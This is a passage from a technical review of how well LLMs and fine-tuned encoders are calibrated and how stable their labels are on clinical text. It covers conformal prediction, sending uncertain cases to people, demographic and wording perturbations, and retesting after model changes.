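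ABI ranked its labels well but was badly calibrated. With an accuracy of 97.5% and an ECE of 0.278, its average confidence must have been only about 70% to 75%. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but a hospital that accepted only labels with confidence above 90% would send many correct ones for checking. Repeated answers had a lower ECE than ABI but were much worse at revealing errors. Their least certain fifth of cases contained about 28% of their errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth and about 88% for M-SMC's least certain fifth. Sharma and colleagues generated answers with little randomness, which tends to make a model repeat itself, so more varied sampling might have given a better result.

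M-SMC's advantage also depends on the LLM. Compared with token probabilities, it lowered ECE by about 0.31 on average, but most of that reduction came from AlpaCare and Orca, two models that did very badly with ordinary prompts. AlpaCare got 5.4% of cases right with token probabilities, worse than random guessing among seven labels. For the other four LLMs, the average reduction was about 0.11.

The simulations may matter less than the embeddings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a classifier that compares the real case with an average embedding for each diagnosis. After temperature scaling on 20% of the MultiCaRe cases (about 134), this classifier was 96.4% accurate, with an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC for errors of 0.950. M-SMC with Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.922 on the same cases. A hospital that can label about a hundred cases therefore has an alternative that needs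 much less computation.

M-SMC is more useful when there are no labelled examples, or when some texts fit none of the classes. On symptom descriptions from outside the six classes, it spread its probability almost evenly across the six, while token probabilities stayed more concentrated. But the main results relied on OpenAI's embedding service, so a hospital using the same setup would have to send patient text to OpenAI. With a local embedding model, accuracy on the mouth conditions was only 81.3%.

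M-SMC also made some errors with high confidence. In every error on the mouth conditions, it confused oral cancer with a mucocele, a harmless cyst, and gave the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 89%. Sharma and colleagues warn that if the LLM's simulated patients are biased towards one diagnosis, the method can become confident in the wrong answer. Someone reviewing only the uncertain cases would then miss the error.

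### Calibration on PET/CT reports

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned encoders were much better calibrated than prompted LLMs. A PET/CT scan shows where a radioactive sugar collects in the body and helps doctors judge how far a cancer has spread. As in the ultrasound study, the researchers inserted errors into real reports. They used 3,000 unaltered test reports from Oxford and 8,500 copies with an error in the conclusion, such as the wrong side, the wrong site or "mild" instead of "severe".

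BERT models of four sizes were trained from scratch on about 25,000 PET/CT reports, then trained to detect errors inserted into reports. The LLMs in the table had six example reports in the prompt. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's predicted probability that a report contains an error with how often such reports actually contain one.

| | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | ECE |
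|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 layers | 6 million | 75.9% | 9.1% | 0.165 |
| BERT, 6 layers | 15 million | 94.4% | 5.8% | About 0.03 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 94 million | 94.6% | 7.9% | About 0.03 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 83.1% | 8.3% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 83.5% | 6.8% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 76.9% | 3.1% | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning did not guarantee good calibration, since the smallest BERT model was less well calibrated than the prompted Qwen3 and Llama. Fine-tuning Llama with QLoRA raised its balanced accuracy to 94.4%, level with the six-layer encoder, but Warr and colleagues do not report its ECE, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuned LLM would have been as well calibrated as the larger encoders. They also did not try temperature scaling, which might have narrowed the calibration gap between the prompted models and the larger encoders.

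Warr and colleagues asked the LLMs to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, using 1 or 2 for ambiguous evidence. More than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. Asking for a rating could also change the labels. Llama's false positive rate rose from 27.3% to 39.1% when the prompt included this request.

Even the encoders' good calibration applies only to the benchmark, where 74% of reports contain an error. If 4% of everyday reports had such errors, the odds correction for triage scores would turn a 90% probability of an error into about 12%. A hospital would have to make this correction before showing the scores to radiologists.

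Unfamiliar wording is another risk. Warr and colleagues removed errors involving certain pairs of severity terms from the training data, retrained the encoders, and tested them on those errors. Leaving out "mild" and "severe" lowered the six-layer model's recall from 96.2% to 71.7%. Part of this fall came from having fewer severity errors to learn from, since recall on the remaining severity errors was only 78.9%. Leaving out "faint" and "intense", a rarer pair, lowered recall by 1.5 points. The study doesn't report ECE for these tests, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence stayed calibrated. If confidence stayed high while the model missed more errors, users could not have relied on it to spot them.

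### Examples and repeated answers in an epilepsy study

Better prompts can make an LLM more confident without making it much more accurate. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs 1,269 short descriptions of seizures and asked how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. The reference labels came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgeons removed the region.

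The researchers calculated confidence from entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads likelihood across the seven regions. If p_i is the likelihood of region i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, and confidence is 1 − H/log₂ 7. Confidence is 0 if all seven regions are equally likely and 1 if one region has 100%. A model that gives one region 70% and the others 5% each has a confidence of 0.41, whether or not the 70% region is correct.

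Five examples in the prompt raised average confidence by 13.75%, and examples with an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. Generating five answers with step-by-step reasoning and keeping the most typical one raised it the most, by 35.25%, but GPT-4's F1 with this method was 53.4%, only slightly above its 52.3% with no examples. The task is hard even for specialists; two clinicians who judged 81 of the descriptions scored 48.8% and 46.8%.

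The extra confidence was partly justified, because several weaker models became more accurate with better prompts. Brier scores improved too. Dani and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from calibration.

The confidence score also does not directly reflect how much the five answers disagreed, because it uses only the likelihoods from the answer closest to the median. If three answers favoured the temporal lobe and two the frontal lobe, the chosen answer could still give the temporal lobe 90%. Averaging the likelihoods across all five answers would preserve some of the disagreement.

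### Sending uncertain cases to people

In selective classification, a program keeps the labels it is confident about and sends the other texts to people. Coverage is the share of texts it keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. A useful confidence score makes risk fall as coverage falls. For example, *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* describes a system for cancer registries, which wanted an error rate of at most 3%. The system's developers tried confidence thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999 and chose the lowest that gave 97% accuracy on the validation reports.

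*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 ways of scoring uncertainty in fine-tuned encoders. On diagnoses from outpatient visits, using the best score to set aside the 40% most uncertain cases raised accuracy by 15%. This is a large gain, but staff would have to label the set-aside cases themselves.

The best confidence score depends on the task. Monte Carlo dropout runs an encoder several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. It reached 0.49 for predicting death from hospital notes, on a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is perfect, and this was the best result on that task. For assigning diagnosis codes, all three versions of the method fell below zero, so choosing cases at random would have worked better. A hospital therefore has to test a confidence score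 on its own task before relying on it.

When a text can have several labels, a program can send a person only the doubtful labels instead of the whole text. For diagnosis codes, this raised accuracy much more than setting aside whole notes did. F1 improved when the program set aside about 10% of labels but fell when it set aside many more. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that the probabilities were better calibrated for some codes than for others, so a single threshold removed too many correct codes.

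### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *SAFER* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. A team takes n labelled texts that it did not use for training, called the calibration set. For each text, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true label. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the accepted error rate. For a new text, the set includes every label whose score, calculated the same way, is no higher than the cut-off.

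With 99 calibration texts and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. For the effusion report with probabilities of 14%, 63% and 23%, the set would be "uncertain" and "present". A hospital could automatically accept the label when the set contains only one, and send the other reports to a radiologist.

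The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration texts and the new text were equally likely to come in any order. The new text's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. If the hospital introduces a new report template or starts treating different patients, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

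Coverage here is the share of texts whose prediction set contains the right label. The guaranteed 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so coverage with any one set can be higher or lower, especially if the set is small. It typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration texts and by about 7 with 19. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that the method remains valuable when the calibration set is large enough. Labelling a larger calibration set again reduces the labelling work that few-shot prompting saves.

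The guarantee also holds only on average across patients, so it can fail for some groups. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, a GPT model predicted early death from notes on the first 24 hours of intensive care. Coverage was above the 90% target overall but well below it for patients who survived. A separate cut-off for each label would address this, but a 90% target then requires at least nine calibration texts per label. If 1% of messages are emergencies, a clinic would have to label about 900 messages to find nine emergencies.

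Shrestha and Kim used a related method to limit the share of errors among the labels a program accepts. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick marked anatomical terms and findings in 100 chest X-ray reports and classified each finding as present, absent or uncertain. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted items in the calibration half were wrong.

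| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the test half, accepting almost everything | 80.2% | 84.9% |
| Share of items sent for review | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Precision of accepted items on the test half | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Both models missed the 90% target on the test half. The lowest threshold that meets a target on one set leaves no margin for chance, so the result on new data can easily be worse. Shrestha and Kim attribute Llama's lower review rate to better confidence scores. Part of the difference must also come from Llama's higher starting precision, because reaching the target meant removing about half of GPT-4.1's errors but only about a third of Llama's.

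When each kind of item had its own threshold, no threshold met the target for "uncertain" findings, so all of them had to be reviewed for both models. Only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's "uncertain" findings and 44.4% of Llama's were correct. On drug labels, GPT-4.1 got 97.7% of items right and was mostly underconfident. A team therefore cannot reuse a threshold from one kind of document on another.

### How people respond

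A prompt can also let an LLM decline to answer, but models usually decline too rarely. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered medical questions, but the model declined only five of those 38. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the two LLMs that agreed most closely with physicians never declined to grade an answer, so they flagged none of their errors for review.

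Sending a case to a clinician does not guarantee a better decision. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which clinicians who knew that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who worked without a model. It is also unclear whether people use a set of labels better than one label with a probability, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). A hospital therefore needs to measure the accuracy of final decisions, including those staff make after a model passes them a case.

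Staff also need to check some of the high-confidence labels, because errors like confusing oral cancer with a harmless cyst would otherwise escape review. If they check 300 randomly chosen high-confidence labels and find no errors, they can be 95% sure that fewer than about 1% of all the high-confidence labels are wrong.

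## Whether labels stay the same when prompts, models or patient descriptions change

When staff check 300 labels, the result applies to the model, prompt and kind of notes that produced them. If the hospital later rewords the prompt or a vendor replaces the model, the same note can get a different label. Such a change is called a flip, and it differs from a fall in accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier labels N notes before and after a change, w labels go from right to wrong, and r go from wrong to right. Then:

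flip rate = (w + r)/N

change in accuracy = (r − w)/N

If 50 of 1,000 patients' labels change from right to wrong and another 50 change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the patients have a new label. That may not matter to a researcher who only counts cases, but it can matter for the 50 patients whose labels are now wrong.

### Adding race and gender to a sentence

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, tested whether labels changed in a study of patients' social circumstances. They labelled sentences from 800 clinic notes on cancer patients in Boston for six topics: employment, housing, transportation, parental status, relationships and social support. One task was to detect any mention of a topic, and the other only adverse mentions, such as unemployment. They fine-tuned BERT and several sizes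 of Flan-T5, a Google language model. Adding synthetic training sentences raised the macro-F1 of the smaller Flan-T5 models by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

The comparison of Flan-T5 with OpenAI's models used sentences that GPT-3.5 had written and people had checked, because privacy rules did not allow real notes to be sent to OpenAI.

| | Any mention | Adverse mention |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned, macro-F1 on real notes | 0.70 | 0.69 |
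| Flan-T5, fine-tuned, macro-F1 on synthetic sentences | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, ten examples, macro-F1 on synthetic sentences | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned, labels changed by descriptors | 14.3% | 9.9% |
| ChatGPT, labels changed by descriptors | 21.5% | 18.2% |

Neither approach had a clearly higher F1. Flan-T5 scored 0.92, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.95. The comparison also could not show how many false alarms GPT-4 would raise, because every synthetic sentence mentioned at least one topic, whereas about 97% of sentences in the real notes mentioned none.

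For the last two rows, GPT-4 inserted a race or ethnicity and a gender into each sentence, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower", and the researchers compared each model's labels before and after. On the "any mention" task, the descriptors changed about 60 of Flan-T5's 419 labels and 90 of ChatGPT's, a statistically significant difference. The fine-tuned model's rate was therefore two-thirds of ChatGPT's on this task. Guevara and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models' rate as nearly half of ChatGPT's, which fits only the adverse task.

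These models date from 2023, and Flan-T5's advantage may have other causes. GPT-3.5 wrote some of Flan-T5's training sentences as well as the test sentences, so the style was familiar. ChatGPT also had no definitions of the topics, and its labels changed most often on social support (27 of 48 sentences), which is hard to define. *Integration of Large Language Models and Traditional Deep Learning* (2025) gives a fuller prompt for this task, with rules from the annotation guide by Guevara and colleagues. One rule is that naming a patient's city does not count as mentioning housing. Such rules might have prevented some of ChatGPT's label changes.

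### Comparing descriptors with ordinary rewording

Newer models have changed their answers at similar rates in tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six LLMs answered 150 medical exam questions without a demographic prefix and with each of six prefixes, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. But a model might also change its answer after an edit unrelated to demographics.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, edited 919 exam questions that describe a patient and checked whether DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, so most of the changes after the gender swap probably came from editing the text rather than from the gender itself.

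A reanalysis of MedPerturb, an earlier test that had found LLMs sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, compared each original edit with rewordings that changed the same share of tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold. The method can still detect real bias, since it found a clear gender effect when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies.

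Guevara and colleagues did not include a rewording control, so their result shows that Flan-T5 was more stable than ChatGPT when the text changed, but not that it was less biased. Some of the edits may also have changed more than the descriptor. The example edit in their GPT-4 prompt changed "Owner operator food truck" to "Asian woman owner operator of a food truck", which also adds the words "of a".

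Equal flip rates do not rule out bias, however, so a test also has to record the direction of each flip. Changing "man" to "woman" could flip as many labels as rewording the message does. But if every flip from the gender change lowered the message's urgency, while rewording raised it as often as it lowered it, only the gender change would put one group at a disadvantage.

Other measures of fairness can miss this kind of bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five LLMs on 18,714 descriptions of emergency patients. DeepSeek-V3.1's urgency ratings shifted in a consistent direction with gender, even though its calibration differed little between men and women (a gap of 0.013). Comparing groups of different patients, as ClinicRealm's fairness analysis did, can also miss a model whose output changes when the gender in a patient's description is changed. None of these newer tests included a classifier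 fine-tuned for the task, so they do not show whether the advantage Guevara and colleagues found still holds.

### False labels of drug use

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested prompted and fine-tuned models on the same hospital notes. The models had to decide from the social history in each note whether the patient used drugs now, had used them in the past, or had done neither. The table shows how often the models wrongly reported drug use.

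| False positive rate | Patient uses or used alcohol | No known alcohol use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 66% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 48% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, warned not to assume | 41% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step-by-step prompt | 34% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 32% | 12% |

Fine-tuning more than halved the small model's error rate on patients with a history of alcohol use, but a step-by-step prompt brought the larger model's error rate to almost the same level. Both models still wrongly reported drug use for about a third of these patients.

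To test whether the mention of alcohol caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted it and reran the models. The zero-shot 70B model's false positive rate fell from 66% to 55%, and the fine-tuned model's from 32% to 27%. The mention therefore explains only part of the difference between the two columns, and the notes on patients who drink probably differ in other ways.

False positives were also more common for men. Among patients with a history of alcohol use, the zero-shot 70B model's rate was 71% for men and 54% for women, and the fine-tuned model's was 37% and 22%. Sakib and colleagues interpret this as inappropriate use of the patient's gender. But the percentages imply only 41 women and 104 men, so both differences are of borderline statistical significance. The men and women also had different notes, so changing only the gender in each note would be a better test.

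### Instructions written by different clinicians

*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024) compares instructions that 12 medical professionals wrote for the same ten classification tasks and six extraction tasks. Each professional wrote one instruction per task, and the researchers ran every instruction on seven open LLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On classification, the gap between the best and worst instruction reached 0.6 in AUROC. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the worst instruction in that case scored 0.4 or less, which is below chance.

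Splitting long notes into pieces may have enlarged the gaps, because the researchers counted a whole note as positive if the model answered "yes" to any piece. Suppose a note without the condition has ten pieces, and one instruction produces a false "yes" on 5% of pieces and another on 10%. If the errors are independent, the false positive rate for whole notes is 40% with the first instruction and 65% with the second. Chance also contributed to the gaps, since some tasks had only 86 test patients.

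Experience with LLMs did not reliably help people write better instructions, and models trained on medical text were no more robust than general ones. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues measured overall performance and did not count how often individual labels changed. They also did not test a fine-tuned classifier, but such a model does not depend on an instruction in the same way. Guevara and colleagues put "summarize" before every sentence they gave to Flan-T5, and it still learned to return topic labels because the training examples contained them.

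Recent large models seem much less sensitive to wording. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested four equivalent prompts on a task combining medical images with patient histories. Agreement between the prompts (kappa) was 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.95 for GPT-5. In a related test with different templates, it was 0.65 for MedGemma and 0.42 for MedGemma 1.5. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) found that the accuracy of the small model Yi-1.5-Chat in outpatient referral ranged from 44% to 71% across prompting methods, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 varied less. A hospital that chooses a small local model for privacy therefore has more reason to test several wordings.

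### Number, choice and order of examples

Adding examples to a prompt can make a model less sensitive to how the instruction is worded. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) links much of this sensitivity to prompts that don't fully specify the task, and finds that adding examples reduces it most consistently. It tested general tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic.

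The number of few-shot examples affected the scores of the triage models that Zhou and Li tested, and the choice of example patients affected the results in CliniBench.

Zhou and Li did not test the order of the examples separately. Order can affect the label because an LLM processes a prompt from left to right, so each example changes how it processes later ones. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, but twelve have about 479 million, so a team can test only a sample of those. If several random orders give clearly different scores on the validation set, a single published score for that prompt depends partly on luck. A fine-tuned classifier avoids this problem when it labels text because its prompt contains no examples.

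### Tone and typing errors in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine kinds of edit to questions from cancer patients and health questions from Reddit. Some edits changed the patient's gender or made the tone more anxious or dramatic. Others added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. GPT-4 and three other LLMs answered each message. One of the four, Llama 3 8B, also converted all the replies into yes-or-no labels, such as whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

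Answers can differ between runs even if the message stays the same, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted that variation. The table shows how much more often the advice about managing at home changed after an edit than between runs of the same message.

| Edit | Extra changes in advice, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
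| Typing errors | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All capitals | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but wrong advice to stay at home became about four percentage points more common on average, so other answers must have improved. In a separate test on 1,333 exam-style cases, the edits lowered diagnostic accuracy by about seven points.

Subtracting the variation between identical runs does not separate the effect of tone or gender from the effect of rewording in general, which was Yang and colleagues' objection. But a typing error that changes the advice is a problem for the patient whatever the mechanism.

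Some tone changes may have altered the medical meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared LLMs with clinicians on similar edits. GPT-4o's accuracy was 91.7% on the original messages, slightly above the clinicians' 90.5%. Dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. But on cases where the clinicians' judgement was stable, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the type of edit. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to come from messages where the new wording also affected clinicians. Neither study tested a fine-tuned classifier. An encoder could also have trouble with typing errors, because a misspelt word splits into different tokens.

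### Repeated runs and replaced models

An LLM can give different labels when the same prompt is run twice, because the software often picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model labels a note "present" with a probability of 90% and "absent" with 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If each label is instead the majority of three runs, two such labels will disagree about 5% of the time, but labeling costs three times as much.

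Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation because the software always picks the most probable token. Small numerical differences on a hosted service can still change the label when two tokens are almost equally probable. A fine-tuned encoder has no random step in normal use, so it gives the same label each time, apart from similar numerical effects. Retraining it produces a different model, which needs to be tested again.

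Users of a hosted LLM may not control when the model changes. OpenAI's cheapest model, for example, changed from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna between July and October 2026. *New model, old risks* shows how an upgrade can affect particular groups. It tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once with no description of the patient's background and once with each of 32 descriptions. For several descriptions of LGBTQIA+ patients, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. The clinical details were the same for every group, so average accuracy on ordinary cases might not reveal this problem.

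Replacing a model can also improve the labels. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a radiologist on hedged findings more often than Doubao had. A hospital that runs a model with downloadable weights can choose when to switch models, whether it uses prompting or fine-tuning.

### When the notes change

A fine-tuned model can become less accurate when the notes change, even if its weights stay the same. Guevara and colleagues tested their model for detecting any mention of social circumstances on two other collections. Its macro-F1 was 0.70 on the original collection, 0.71 on notes about immunotherapy patients from the same hospital system, and 0.55 on MIMIC-III.

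The MIMIC-III notes came from intensive care at another hospital between 2001 and 2008, while the training notes dated from 2015 to 2022, so the result cannot show whether the hospital, the patients or the period caused the drop. Nearly 60% of the drop comes from housing and transportation, which had only three sentences each in the MIMIC-III test set. The fall in F1 on social support, from 0.60 to 0.33, is better evidence because it was measured on 122 sentences.

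Guevara and colleagues did not test a prompted LLM on MIMIC-III, and one might have done just as badly. The earlier transfer tests on biased language showed no consistent advantage for prompting or fine-tuning. Revising a prompt is faster than retraining a model, but either way someone must first notice that the notes have changed.

### What to record and retest

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, list 19 main items that medical studies of LLMs should report. Several would help someone trace a changed label:

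- the model's name, version and last training date
- the prompts, how the researchers chose them, and the data they used to develop them
- the settings, such as the temperature and random seed
- the date on which a closed model produced the answers
- the dates of the oldest and newest texts
- the results after any update to the model

*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviewed 23 kidney medicine studies and found that many lacked details of the model and the prompts. A hospital could store these details with every batch of labels, along with the order of the examples and the program that converts the model's replies into labels.

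Before changing a model or prompt, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred notes. On a yes-or-no task, experts need to review only the notes whose labels differ, because only those affect the change in accuracy. Suppose 40 of 500 labels differ, and experts who do not know which version gave which label judge the new label correct in 25 cases and the old label correct in 15. The new version then has 10 more correct labels, so its accuracy on this set is 2 percentage points higher. This difference is too small to be sure the new version is better, and the review does not reveal errors that both versions make.

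Researchers can use the same notes to test edits that should not matter, such as typing errors, and to compare the effect of changing a patient's race or gender with that of ordinary rewording. They also need to test edits that should matter, because a model that ignores a dangerous fall in blood pressure is stable but its predictions are of little use. *DeVisE* (2025) changed patients' vital signs as well as their demographic details.

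Staff cannot detect changes in new notes by retesting the classifier on a fixed set of old ones, because an unchanged classifier will keep giving the old notes the same labels. They have to label a fresh random sample at regular intervals and whenever the hospital introduces a new template or starts treating different patients. With 300 notes and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so staff could easily miss a fall to 88% with one sample. They would need to combine several samples to detect a slow decline.
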